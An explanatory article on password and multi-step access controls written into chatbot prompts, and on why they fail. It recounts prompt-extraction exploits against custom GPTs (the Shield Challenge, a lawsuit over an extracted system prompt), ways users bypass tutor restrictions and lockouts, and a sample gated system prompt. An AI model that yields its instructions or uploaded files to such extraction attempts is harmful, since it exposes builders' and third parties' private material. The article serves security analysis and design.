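# Gamified prompt-based access controls for language-model tools: how they work and their practical limits

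## What prompt-based access controls are and where they came from

A prompt-based access control is a rule in a language model's instructions telling it to withhold something until the user meets a condition. Builders of custom chatbots were writing such rules by late 2023. Some rules require a single password, while others require the user to complete a series of actions, the access steps, before the chatbot is supposed to do its job.

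A consultant who helps charities apply for grants might build a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user configures with instructions, files and tools, and can share) to draft applications. Only paying clients should use it, so the consultant instructs the model to answer every message with a request for a client code until the user enters the right one. The model should then ask which fund the client wants to apply to, and accept only funds on a list. Next, it should ask the client to upload the charity's budget. It should draft nothing until the user has completed all three steps.

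To a visitor, the consultant's steps look much like a login page. But a login page uses a program to compare what the visitor typed with a stored value, whereas these steps rely on a language model with a paragraph of English in its prompt.

### One stream of text

The model writes each reply from its context, which consists of the system prompt (the builder's instructions, placed before the user's messages), the conversation so far, text from files, and the results of any tools. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) describes how the model turns this context into a reply. The material sits in one buffer of limited size as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token, a sampler draws one, and the process repeats with that token added. Nothing checks the text between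 one token and the next. If the output contains a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as sending an email, other software carries it out and adds the result to the same buffer.

When a client types the right code, the code appears twice in the context, once in the system prompt and once in the client's message. This repetition makes the model far more likely to ask the next question than to refuse. No separate program looks up the code, and the consultant's GPT has no record that step one is complete except the conversation itself, half of which the user writes.

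Telephone networks once had a similar problem because calls and control commands shared a channel, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switches. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts that engineers fixed this with a redesigned system, standard by the 1980s, that carried commands on a separate channel. Language models have had no such redesign. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that current models enforce no security boundary inside a prompt because they only predict the next token. He doubts that anyone will ever completely fix this weakness.

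### Authentication, authorization and enforcement

Security engineers divide access control into three jobs: authentication verifies who someone is, authorization determines what that person may do, and enforcement stops them from doing anything else. In an ordinary web application, a login system handles authentication, a table of permissions handles authorization, and code that rejects forbidden requests handles enforcement.

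The consultant has given all of these jobs to the model. The client code serves as weak authentication, because it shows only that a visitor knows the code, which a client can pass to a friend. The authorization is the sentence saying that people who finish the steps may have drafts. The only enforcement is the model's tendency to keep refusing until a visitor has finished them. Weak authentication might not matter much to a consultant who only wants to discourage strangers, but weak enforcement matters more because a visitor who gets past it needs neither the code nor the budget.

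### A ranking learned in training

Suppose a visitor without the code asks for a draft anyway. The visitor's instruction now conflicts with the builder's. The instruction hierarchy, a model's trained tendency to rank the builder's instructions above the user's, favours the builder. Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024. *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), gives the current order: system messages from the model's provider, messages from the developer who builds on the model, the user's messages, then the results of tools. OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level, which the model should respect in letter and spirit when instructions clash.

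Guo and colleagues define the rule in terms of sets. B₀ is the set of all possible replies, and Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at rank i. The rule works down from the highest rank. If Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ overlap, then Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, so the lower-ranked instruction narrows the choice. If they don't overlap, then Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ and the lower-ranked instruction is ignored. The consultant's rule leaves only replies without a draft in them. None of these satisfies a demand for a draft, so the model should ignore the demand. Some of them are in French, however, so a visitor who also asks for an answer in French should get the refusal in French.

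The definition resolves conflicts between instructions, but it doesn't cover how to decide whether a condition has been met. A visitor who writes that the budget was entered earlier is making a factual claim, not contradicting the consultant's rule, and the model has to judge that claim from the text it has.

Models learn the ranking of instructions through practice. In the training that Guo and colleagues describe, one model writes messages meant to make a second model break a higher-ranked instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program scores the second model's replies. In other tasks the password is not confidential, and refusing to give it counts as a failure, because otherwise a model could score well by refusing whenever it sees a password. This training raised the average score of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, from 84.1% to 94.1%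 across 16 tests of whether it kept to the ranking. Against people who adapted their attempts as they went, the score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, which still leaves roughly one failure in eight.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give too much weight to the user's request, even when a privileged instruction forbids it. The provider's software labels each stretch of text with its source, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models infer the source largely from how the text reads, and often rely on that instead of the label when the two conflict.

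Access steps are also limited by the number of privilege levels a model learns. Training fixes the labels, so models learn fewer than five levels, as *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. The consultant wants to distinguish clients from strangers, but the model has one label for both, and typing the right code does not change it.

### The forms that access steps take

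The simplest form is a single password. In *Share CustomGPTs to "user"*, a 2025 discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a builder wanted to share a GPT with only one client. One reply suggested setting a secret word and instructing the GPT to refuse everything after a wrong one. A password can also protect the GPT's instructions. Another builder on the forum wanted a password for debugging, and wrote a rule that the GPT should disclose its instructions only to someone who supplied it.

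Ordered codes are harder for the model to handle because it has to track the user's place in the sequence as well as match each entry. A quiz also requires judgement, since the model must decide whether to accept a partly correct or oddly worded answer. A quest is a quiz or a set of codes with a story around it. A required upload, like the charity's budget, tests whether the user has a particular document. The model can read the file but cannot verify where it came from, so a made-up budget may pass.

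A lockout after wrong answers is among the weakest forms of access control in a custom GPT. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* explains that these chatbots don't use memory of previous conversations, so a locked-out user can reset the count by opening a new chat. Builders also cannot read users' conversations, so the consultant would never learn that someone had spent an afternoon guessing codes.

People call such steps "gamified". The steps may feel like a game, but the consultant wants clients to finish them and strangers to give up. People also use the word for projects in which players are meant to beat the control. *Multi-GPT Quest*, a challenge that one builder posted on the forum, has six stages, each with a GPT instructed to protect a different secret, and players win by getting the secrets out. GitHub's *A free hands-on course on AI security* describes HackMerlin, in which a cartoon wizard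 guards a password. Larger games of this type, such as Gandalf and Tensor Trust, have given researchers test data.

The builders of these games kept scoring separate from the guard. HackMerlin has a separate box where the player submits the password, and Multi-GPT Quest ran on a backend that registered players and kept a leaderboard. One player who had found the first secret still could not get it accepted because they had missed that answers needed a special command.

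### November 2023

OpenAI announced custom GPTs on 6 November 2023 in *Introducing GPTs* (2023), which said that anyone could build one without writing code. The company said it would open a store later that month and, in the coming months, pay builders according to how many people used their GPTs. Many builders had little to sell beyond their instructions. The programmer Willison (2023), in *Exploring GPTs*, called the most useful of his own early GPTs "effectively a bookmarked system prompt".

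Those instructions were easy to obtain. Willison asked GPT Builder, OpenAI's chatbot for making custom GPTs, for its instructions and got what looked like the full text after two requests. The text was dated 13 November, one week after the launch. Prompt leakage is the disclosure of a system prompt, or something written in it, to a user. Researchers have since measured how often it happens.

Builders were already comparing defences. In *How can you protect your GPT?*, BPS_Software (2023) had by 14 November directed worried builders to another discussion of the problem. *Protect your codes for GTPS* (2023), a post edited on 22 November, offered protective text for builders to paste above their own instructions, because otherwise anyone could obtain those instructions just by asking.

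The description of the technique as gamified comes from a later post in *How can you protect your GPT?*. The contributor wrote that all the prompt-based methods in the thread could be cracked, and that the best anyone had managed was a "gamified version of security protocols" that locked users out until they followed specific steps. The contributor "really could not tell you" what practical use it had. The post recommended keeping real secrets in better-protected storage and building any product worth guarding outside ChatGPT, in software the builder controlled. This was one person's untested opinion in the first weeks of a new product, but it distinguished locking people out of a function from keeping a secret, which other builders were confusing.

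Some time before 11 December, a builder on the same forum posted a game called the Shield Challenge in the thread *Magic words can reveal all of prompts of the GPTs* (2023). The game was a custom GPT with one secret phrase in its instructions and another in an attached file, and the builder invited members to extract both. One member soon posted the instructions, including the phrase. The builder responded with a longer, sterner second version that stated its main prohibition twice and told the model to resist pleading, threats and deception. Members posted that version too, along with the contents of the file.

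The members almost certainly had the real instructions, though models do sometimes invent them when asked. The builder had published the second version's rules in *How can you protect your GPT?* with the phrase masked, and the members' copies match those rules and fill in the phrase. The episode can't be used to estimate a success rate, because nobody counted the failed attempts and the model was from 2023. The builder took it well, saying that trying to protect GPTs at all costs was a bad strategy and that the interest was educational.

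Other builders were more critical. When someone posted the debugging password rule in *Magic words can reveal all of prompts of the GPTs*, another person replied that it "Protects only against idle curiosity". A contributor to *There's No Way to Protect Custom GPT Instructions* recalled that the code books that came with early Amiga games had failed to stop pirates and had annoyed paying customers. Builders in *Reverse engineering GPTs and grabbing knowledge files* concluded that anyone who needed to show particular information to particular people should instead use a real sign-in, through the OAuth standard, and actions, which connect a GPT to an outside service.

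### Sharing settings in late 2026

Users continued to want something simpler, and in March 2025 ollie168 (2025), in *Feature Request*, seconded a request for built-in password protection. OpenAI's settings do not include it. According to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, as of late 2026 builders can share a GPT with invited people only, anyone in their workspace who has the link, the whole workspace, anyone with the link, or the public through the GPT Store. Direct invitations, to as many as 100 people or groups, are available only in workspaces managed by an organization, so an "invite-only" GPT on a personal account is accessible only to its builder.

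A consultant with a personal account can therefore only share the GPT by link, which recipients can pass on as easily as a code. Workspaces carry a different risk, because builders can let colleagues view a GPT's settings as well as chat with it. Anyone with that permission can presumably read the access steps, including the codes.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. By 18 August 2026, personal accounts could no longer create or publish new ones, according to a note in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), and creation ended in most Enterprise workspaces on 26 October. OpenAI has scheduled retirement for 11 December 2026 in standard Enterprise workspaces, and for 11 February 2027 in those under the US government's FedRAMP security programme or with an approved deferral. The transition applies to every ChatGPT plan, though the details vary, according to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement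 and migration FAQ*.

The replacements are plugins, which bundle instructions with connections to outside services. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin cannot reach content beyond the connected account's permissions, and installing it does not bypass a service's sign-in. For those connections, authentication and enforcement happen outside the model. But a plugin can also consist of instructions alone, and some builders will be able to migrate a GPT's published instructions into one. Any access steps written in those instructions would still be plain English text after the move.

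## Deciding what the access steps are for

The consultant's three steps serve different purposes. The client code keeps strangers out, while the questions about the fund and the budget help clients, because a draft written without that information would be poor. To judge whether a step is worth having, a builder needs to know what it gives access to and who is trying to get that access.

Users fall roughly into three groups. Cooperative users follow the steps because they want what the steps lead to. Curious users try a shortcut once or twice, perhaps by demanding the draft straight away, and then give up. Determined users make many attempts, open new conversations and study the replies. People can change groups under pressure. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations between students and chatbots. In the optional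 study tools, students' messages became 36% to 96% shorter around assessments. Similarly, a client who usually answers the consultant's questions patiently may want to skip them an hour before a deadline.

Few users seem determined to get round a chatbot's instructions when they have little to gain. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026) followed 309 students on a cybersecurity course who used a chatbot instructed to guide them with questions. Although the students were learning to break into computer systems, only 3.5% of their 142,526 messages asked directly for a solution, and the researchers saw no systematic attempts to get round the instructions. But the chatbot had no copy of the solutions, and the students had agreed to let researchers collect their conversations. Users would probably try harder to get round a GPT's access steps if there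 were something valuable behind them.

### What a bypass costs the builder

Some builders want to keep the wording of their instructions secret. If it leaks, they lose whatever a competitor can gain from it, which may be very little. For example, OpenAI's study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides students with questions instead of quick answers, runs on written instructions. Willison (2025) tried a few ways of extracting them, got the same text each time, and remarked that OpenAI mostly doesn't seem to hide its system prompts any more. A competitor who copied these instructions would still not have ChatGPT to use them with.

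OpenEvidence, which runs an AI tool for medical professionals, valued its wording far more highly. In February 2025 it sued a rival, Pathway Medical, and called its system prompt one of its "crown jewels", according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). It alleged that Pathway had used stolen medical credentials to get into the tool and then prompted it to reveal the instructions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). OpenEvidence withdrew the case after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway, so the court never decided whether the prompt was a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Bloomberg Law also reports that OpenEvidence has dropped its trade-secret claims against Doximity, though a federal judge has let claims of computer fraud,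 breach of contract and unjust enrichment go ahead. A builder whose business depends on secret wording therefore can't count on trade-secret law to provide a remedy if it leaks.

Leaks of uploaded files can do more harm because the files may belong to someone else. A contributor to *There's No Way to Protect Custom GPT Instructions* reported downloading complete copyrighted PDFs from a GPT after a little prompting. If the consultant uploads past applications as examples, a leak could expose other charities' budgets and staff names, and changing the prompt afterwards wouldn't undo it. Another contributor to the same thread advised builders to treat everything they give a GPT as public. The GPT should therefore contain only files that could safely be public, and those don't need a lock.

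A tool that acts on the world can do damage beyond the chat. Suppose the consultant adds one that emails finished applications to funders. A stranger who gets past the steps could send a bogus application in the consultant's name, which they couldn't do with an ordinary chatbot. Even one bypass might be too many, so tools like this need a server-side check, which is run by ordinary code outside the model and whose result the conversation cannot change. Builders on the forum gave similar advice early on. One recommended calling outside software for anything that had to work the same way every time, because a few lines of code did the job better than masses of instructions.

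If a tool is meant for paying users or members, an uninvited user costs the builder a fee only if that person would otherwise have paid. A builder whose own app calls a model through a paid service also pays for each uninvited conversation. These losses add up user by user, so an access step that turns away half the uninvited users saves roughly half the money.

### When the base model can already do it

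Ordinary ChatGPT can draft grant applications too. Even if the access steps made the consultant's GPT refuse every stranger, a stranger could open a plain chat, paste in the fund's guidance, describe the charity and ask for a draft. The steps would withhold only what the consultant's GPT would have written differently.

If that difference comes from the past applications the consultant uploaded, the files need protecting. If it comes from a tool that looks up each fund's recent awards, the tool does. Without files or tools, only the prompt remains, and a stranger can reproduce much of its effect by asking the plain model what makes a good application and then asking it to write one. *There's No Way to Protect Custom GPT Instructions* includes one contributor's argument that improving models would make finely tuned instructions irrelevant. That argument fits a prompt that mostly tells a model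 to be thorough and well organised, but it goes too far for one containing a specialist's unpublished knowledge.

Making the steps harder doesn't help. How much time and trouble users have reason to put into getting past the steps, or completing them, depends on how much better the GPT's draft is for them than the plain model's. If the difference is small, steps long enough to put off a stranger will put off a client too.

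People readily go elsewhere when a tutoring chatbot withholds full solutions, because any general chatbot will usually provide them. Engelhardt, a physicist, built a tutoring chatbot for a class of about fifteen. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), he calls it excellent for students willing to engage but useless for those who wanted answers, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away". This is one teacher's impression, and his end-of-semester survey received only one response.

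*Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 132 programming students each used one of four chatbot tutors, all of which held back complete solutions. Twenty students (15%) reported also using another chatbot. The rate was highest, at 23%, for a tutor that could see the student's code but replied only with questions, though the differences between tutors could easily be due to chance. Most of the twenty complained of inadequate guidance. The researchers had told students to use the chatbot provided, so some may not have admitted to using another.

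The table gives a verdict for each asset and kind of user.

| What the builder locks | Cooperative user | Curious user | Determined user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions | No benefit: this user never asks for it | Some deterrence | No protection: one copy can reach everyone |
| Uploaded files | No benefit, unless the steps help the user find the right file | Weak deterrence: keep sensitive files out | No protection, and no way to get the files back |
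| An ability the base model already has | Useful if the steps improve the result | Little effect: the plain model is a substitute | Little effect, even if the steps hold |
| A tool that acts on the world | Useful for preventing accidents | Not enough: one bypass can do harm | No protection: use a server-side check |
| Paid or members-only use | A small nuisance | Worth having if losses are small | No protection: use a real sign-in |

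### Steps that help the people who follow them

Any client who gives the consultant the requested budget gets a better draft. Teachers have tested a similar idea on a much larger scale, with chatbots that ask students to show some work before giving help.

The best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly a thousand mathematics students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. It was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, an ordinary chat with OpenAI's GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, the same chat with a longer prompt. In each of four 90-minute sessions, students reviewed a topic, practised with their class's resources, and then took an exam on similar problems without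 those resources.

The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reproduces the longer prompt's access step, which required the model to ask students what they had done and where they were stuck, and to withhold help until they replied. The model was then supposed to give as little information as possible at first, and never the full solution.

During practice, GPT Base students scored 48% higher than students with only books and notes, and GPT Tutor students scored 127% higher. In the exam, GPT Base students did 17% worse than the books-only group, while GPT Tutor students did about the same. GPT Tutor therefore did not improve learning, although its students believed they had done better.

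The researchers think students using GPT Base copied its answers. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its logical mistakes lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on their scores on the matching exam questions, as one would expect if students had copied the solutions without studying them.

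Bastani and colleagues also put the teachers' correct solutions and a list of common mistakes in GPT Tutor's prompt, so their experiment can't separate the effects of withholding answers and giving the model better information. A web application handled logins and chose each student's version of the chatbot. The laptops were for the chatbot only, and a teacher and another member of staff watched for anyone opening other sites, so the prompt didn't have to control who got in or where else students went.

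Students use study mode unsupervised. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), it relies on system instructions written with teachers and other specialists, and students can switch it off mid-conversation. The guiding questions therefore help only students who choose to keep them instead of getting a quick answer. OpenAI said it used written instructions because it could revise them quickly, and accepted that the mode would behave inconsistently across conversations. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

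OpenAI has since tested study mode with more than 300 college students. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students offered the mode scored roughly 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than students using search engines and videos. In neuroscience the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. The comparison group had no AI, so the gain in microeconomics may have come from having a chatbot rather than from its guiding questions.

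Other experiments suggest that many learners don't need such steps. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. On tests taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use ordinary AI tools scored 7.2 percentage points higher straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used ChatGPT had it explain things. Only 9% mainly had it do the work, and their gains faded. In the Turkish experiment, by contrast, GPT Base students most often just asked for the answer. Steps that require effort probably help most when users would otherwise avoid that effort. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a programming experiment by Bassner and colleagues (2026) in which neither a hint-based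 tutor nor unrestricted ChatGPT gave students a significant learning advantage over working without AI.

Chen and colleagues studied 153 mathematics students at Carnegie Mellon University, who had two ways to get help. A feedback page required them to submit a written proof before it returned any comments. A chatbot was instructed to avoid giving final answers or complete proof steps, but it didn't require students to submit anything. In the researchers' example, a student asks more bluntly each time, and the chatbot supplies more of the proof. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) also observes that students can get past a chatbot's guidance by rephrasing a request or asking more directly, with few social consequences.

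Once all students had access to both the chatbot and the feedback page, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score about 3 points lower on the next exam. Use of the feedback page had no negative association with scores. Students chose which one to use, and less confident students used the chatbot more, so the chatbot may not have caused the lower scores. Still, a builder who needs users to make an attempt first can have the page require it, as the feedback page did.

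Even helpful steps can leave cooperative users stuck. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1,260 sessions with a chemistry tutor that led students through four scripted questions and decided when to move on. Questions helped most when a student first got stuck. If a scripted question had failed, repeating it led to a correct answer on the next turn 28.1% of the time, compared with 39.8% when the tutor addressed the student's mistake. Students who gave up early had often been stuck on repeated questions about concepts before they reached the calculation. These are associations in ordinary use, but they suggest that a client who can't produce a budget needs to be told what is missing, or how to go on without it, rather than asked for it again.

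Strictness may also provoke resistance. Kobler and colleagues scored how often students rejected or ignored a tutor's guidance, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.156 for a biochemistry tutor that gave way when pressed and 0.326 for one that answered only with questions until students showed understanding. The same course used the stricter tutor later in the semester, when students were busier, so its rules may explain only part of the difference. These problems are in addition to false refusals, in which the model turns away a user who has met the condition.

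### The dispute over deterrence

Builders disagree about whether to put up a small obstacle for curious users. In *There's No Way to Protect Custom GPT Instructions*, one builder argued that minor prompt writing "seems worthwhile" if it makes instructions harder to extract, even though it can never be infallible. Another worried that few people will spend 10 to 50 hours on good instructions if someone can take them in ten minutes.

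An opponent replied, "This is DRM - a flawed practice", referring to digital rights management, the technical locks that publishers put on films, music and software. The opponent argued that a thief will get the instructions anyway and rebuild the GPT without the protective text, while honest users put up with worse replies. The opponent compared this to websites that stop visitors selecting text. Someone who wants to copy the whole page will manage it, but a reader who wants one quotation may go elsewhere. Others added that refusal rules use up part of a GPT's 8,000-character limit and take up some of the model's attention, and that a product's real value lies in its engineering and marketing.

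The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The builder who favoured small obstacles agreed that they weren't worth having if they lowered quality, and had used them in only one GPT, made to test them. The two sides still disagreed about how much the obstacles hindered honest users and how many other people they stopped. Nobody in the thread had measured either.

If the consultant has 40 clients who each use the GPT ten times a year, and the code takes a minute to find and enter, clients lose a total of nearly seven hours a year. If the strangers it turns away would never pay, and their chats would cost the consultant nothing, the code saves no money. If several of them would become clients to get access, the code could easily be worth the lost time.

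The case for deterrence is therefore strongest for paid use, where each person turned away can save a fee. The comparison with copy protection applies better to wording and files, because once one determined user has posted them online, people who would have given up at the first refusal can get them too.

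## Writing the access steps and how the model carries them out

Suppose a lecturer on a research methods course builds an assistant that comments on students' essay drafts. The assistant asks for a course code, then an answer about the week's reading, then a typed confirmation that the draft is the student's own work. A student who completes these access steps unlocks a long feedback template that sets out how the lecturer wants comments organised, and an email tool that can send the comments to the student's tutor.

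The code is meant to keep out people who aren't on the course. The reading question sends students back to a chapter they may have skipped, and the confirmation reminds them of the rules on plagiarism.

### From diagram to prompt

Drawing the steps as a state diagram before writing them out helps a builder see which cases the plan has missed. The diagram shows the situations a conversation can be in and the permitted moves between them. OpenAI's *Realtime prompting guide*, written for builders of voice assistants, recommends planning a conversation this way, with a goal for each state and a short, concrete condition for leaving it.

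```
Code ──── three wrong codes ────> Stopped
  |
  | right code
  v
Reading
  |
  | adequate answer
  v
Confirmation
  |
  | typed phrase
  v
Open
```

A student in Reading, Confirmation or Open can also go back to Code and start again. In Code, the assistant only explains the steps. In Reading, it also suggests where to look in the chapter. The template and the email tool are available only in Open, which students can reach only from Confirmation.

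The same plan fits into a short system prompt:

```
# Role
You comment on essay drafts for students on Research Methods.

# Steps
Take the steps in order. Ask for one thing at a time.

1. Code
Ask for the course code, which is RM204-SPRING.
Ignore differences in capitals, spaces and hyphens.
Exit when: the student has given the code.
After three wrong codes, stop and refer the student to the lecturer.

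2. Reading
Ask why people who take vitamins might be healthier than others
even if vitamins do nothing.
Accept any answer that names another difference between the two
groups, such as income or exercise. If the answer misses this,
suggest the section on confounding and invite another try.
Exit when: an answer meets this test.

3. Confirmation
Ask the student to type MY OWN WORK if the draft is theirs.
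Exit when: the student has typed the phrase.

# Once all three steps are complete
Comment on the draft, using the feedback template below.
If the student asks, email the comments to their tutor.
Show the address and the message first. Send only after a yes.
Send each set of comments once, unless the student asks for another copy.

# At any point
Explain the steps if asked.
If the student wants to start again, go back to step 1.
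Until all three steps are complete, do not use the template
or the email tool.

# Feedback template
(two pages of headings, questions and sample comments)
```

The lecturer could put this text into an existing custom GPT or their own app. In some ChatGPT workspaces, they could also turn it into a skill, which OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* describes as a shareable package of instructions, examples and code. Colleagues can install a skill, and ChatGPT may then use it automatically when it seems helpful.

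### One conversation, turn by turn

A student first asks for comments on a draft. The context contains only the system prompt and one message without a code, so the model asks for the code. The student types "rm204 spring". The prompt allows for differences in capitals, spaces and hyphens, so the model moves on to the question about vitamins. The student answers that people who take vitamins probably exercise more. That meets the lecturer's test, so the model asks for the confirmation phrase. The student types it and pastes in the draft, and the model comments on the draft using the template.

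The student then wants a tutor to see the comments and gives an email address. The model shows the address and the message, and the student agrees. The model sends the email with a tool call and then confirms to the student that it was sent.

On the diagram, the conversation has moved from Code to Open. A program running the steps would store the current state, s, and update it after each message, u, by a fixed rule:

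sₜ₊₁ = δ(sₜ, uₜ)

Here δ stands for the arrows in the diagram. Once the program has stored Reading, it has no need to look at the earlier messages again. A language model has no s. It computes each reply, y, from the system prompt, P, and the whole conversation so far:

yₜ = f(P, u₁, y₁, u₂, y₂, …, uₜ)

The model therefore has to infer the student's progress afresh for every reply, and the student wrote every u in the formula.

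Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its documentation that the service developers use to call them keeps no state between requests, so an app has to send the full conversation each time. The earlier replies it sends don't have to have come from Claude, so if the lecturer's app kept the history in the student's browser, the student could edit the assistant's side of it too.

On the ChatGPT website, a user can also bring a custom GPT into an existing conversation, which OpenAI says keeps its current context. A student who has just discussed the vitamin question with ordinary ChatGPT could bring in the course assistant when the conversation already contains a good answer. The lecturer's prompt doesn't cover that case, and the model might accept that answer or ask the question again.

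Models form some internal picture of where a conversation stands. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight open models handling tasks such as bookings. Just before a model acted, simple statistical readouts of its internal activity could usually identify which kinds of detail were relevant, such as whether the user had specified an area or a price. A readout could identify the exact value at least 96% of the time at the point where the user mentioned it, but at most 31% of the time three turns later, when the model was about to act. The value became much easier to read once the researchers supplied the name of the field it belonged to. The models therefore seem to go back to the transcript for a value when they need it, rather than keep a single up-to-date record.

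This matters when people correct themselves, because if the student gives one address for the tutor and then another, both stay in the transcript. In Dokme and Heck's experiments, an old value kept influencing the model after the user had replaced it, though less than half as strongly as when it was current. Four turns after a change, four of the eight models depended more on the original mention than on the correction. These were mostly small models, and larger ones were better at choosing the current value. Still, the risk is a good reason for the lecturer's prompt to have the model display the address before sending anything.

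### Keeping the steps in order

The diagram has no arrow from Code to Open, but the model is only told to take the steps in order. If a student puts the code, an answer and the confirmation into a single message, the model might accept all three or go back and ask for each in turn, because the prompt doesn't cover this case. OpenAI's guide adds an arrow for information given early. In its snowboard shop example, the assistant skips asking for the caller's name if the caller has already given it. The lecturer could do the same, since nothing is lost if a student answers everything at once.

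Keeping steps in order is harder in longer procedures. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave models a ten-step purchasing project in which some steps had to wait for others. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished ones again. An attempt succeeded only if the model carried out every permitted step once, repeated a step only when told to, and did nothing it shouldn't.

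Qwen3-235B, an open model running without step-by-step reasoning, succeeded in 38% of attempts when the transcript was its only record of progress. It succeeded in 55% when every message also included an accurate checklist. With reasoning switched on, it succeeded in 80% from the transcript alone.

Repeating finished work was the most common failure. In one case the model acknowledged that the checklist marked a step as done, then did the step again. Removing the instruction to do each step only once lowered the success rate from 38% to 27%. The course assistant could make the same mistake by sending a second email when a student merely mentions the first, so the lecturer's prompt includes a rule to send comments only once.

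The test was much harder than the lecturer's three steps, because one mistake in 44 turns failed the whole attempt. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a capable model will follow a three-step recipe most of the time, but that given twenty or more rules, it will have dropped some by the fifth step. However, Zhang and colleagues' scripted user was cooperative and never tried to persuade the model that a step was complete.

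Models may also need to learn separately how to hold something back until a condition is met. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations in Chinese, recommends training that rewards models for useful withholding, and argues that longer reasoning won't be enough. It says models should note what they know and what is still missing without producing the finished item early. If the course assistant finishes early, it could send an email that nobody can take back. A builder who needs the steps to happen in order every time has to store the state in a program instead.

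A simpler idea is to have the model write down its progress, perhaps by starting each reply with a line such as "Step 2 of 3". The evidence for this is mixed. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-235B record the status of each step in its replies, and software repeated the record back to it every turn. Success rose to 70%, higher than with the accurate checklist, although the model still repeated finished steps in some attempts. But *StateWise* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, followed the rules less well when it was asked to write out the ones currently in force before answering. Its account of those rules was completely right only 0.3% of the time.

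A progress line is probably safer with a capable model and a fixed list of steps, where there is little to get wrong. It also lets students see how far they have got and object if the assistant has lost its place. But the line is ordinary text in the transcript, and a user can type one too.

### Long conversations

After the student completes the steps, the conversation may go on for an hour, with several drafts and many questions, and the same rules should apply throughout. An older, smaller model may soon stop following some of them. In the *StateWise* test, Llama-3.1-8B followed 89% of the rules in force in its first reply and 65% in its eighth.

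Newer models do better on average, but they differ widely. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a standing rule at the start of a conversation, then made related requests that made the rule harder to follow without mentioning it. For example, a model that had to answer in exactly three bullet points then got questions that invited long explanations. The average score hardly changed, from 90.9% at the third turn to 90.0% at the twelfth. DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored 100% overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.4%, and its score fell ten points between the third turn and the twelfth. A reply scored only if it kept the rule and answered the request, so some of the lost points may reflect poor answers rather than broken rules.

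Conditional rules, which apply only when something else is true, averaged about 89%, the lowest of the five types Zhu and Yuan tested. Every access step is a conditional rule. Facts the model only had to remember did best, at about 94%, but the gap may not mean much because each model had only 25 test items per type.

Zhu and Yuan also tested whether models broke rules because they had forgotten them. They split each conversation into two copies at the same point, made the next request in one, and asked the model to restate the rule in the other. In nearly nine out of ten failures, the model could still state the rule it was breaking. The lecturer therefore learns little by asking the course assistant to restate the rule that email comes last, and has to test it by asking it to send an email too early.

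Repeating a rule close to where it applies may be more useful than stating it more forcefully at the top of the prompt. The lecturer's prompt gives each step its own exit condition and then restates what remains locked. For voice assistants that skip steps or jump ahead, xAI's *Speech to Speech API* similarly recommends dividing the conversation into explicit phases, each with a goal and conditions for leaving it.

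### Why a lockout resets

The lecturer wants the assistant to stop after three wrong codes. A login page keeps count by adding one to a stored number after each failure. The course assistant has no stored count, so the model has to count the wrong codes in the transcript. It may miscount, perhaps by treating a corrected typing error as two failures. A new conversation resets the count because its transcript contains no wrong codes.

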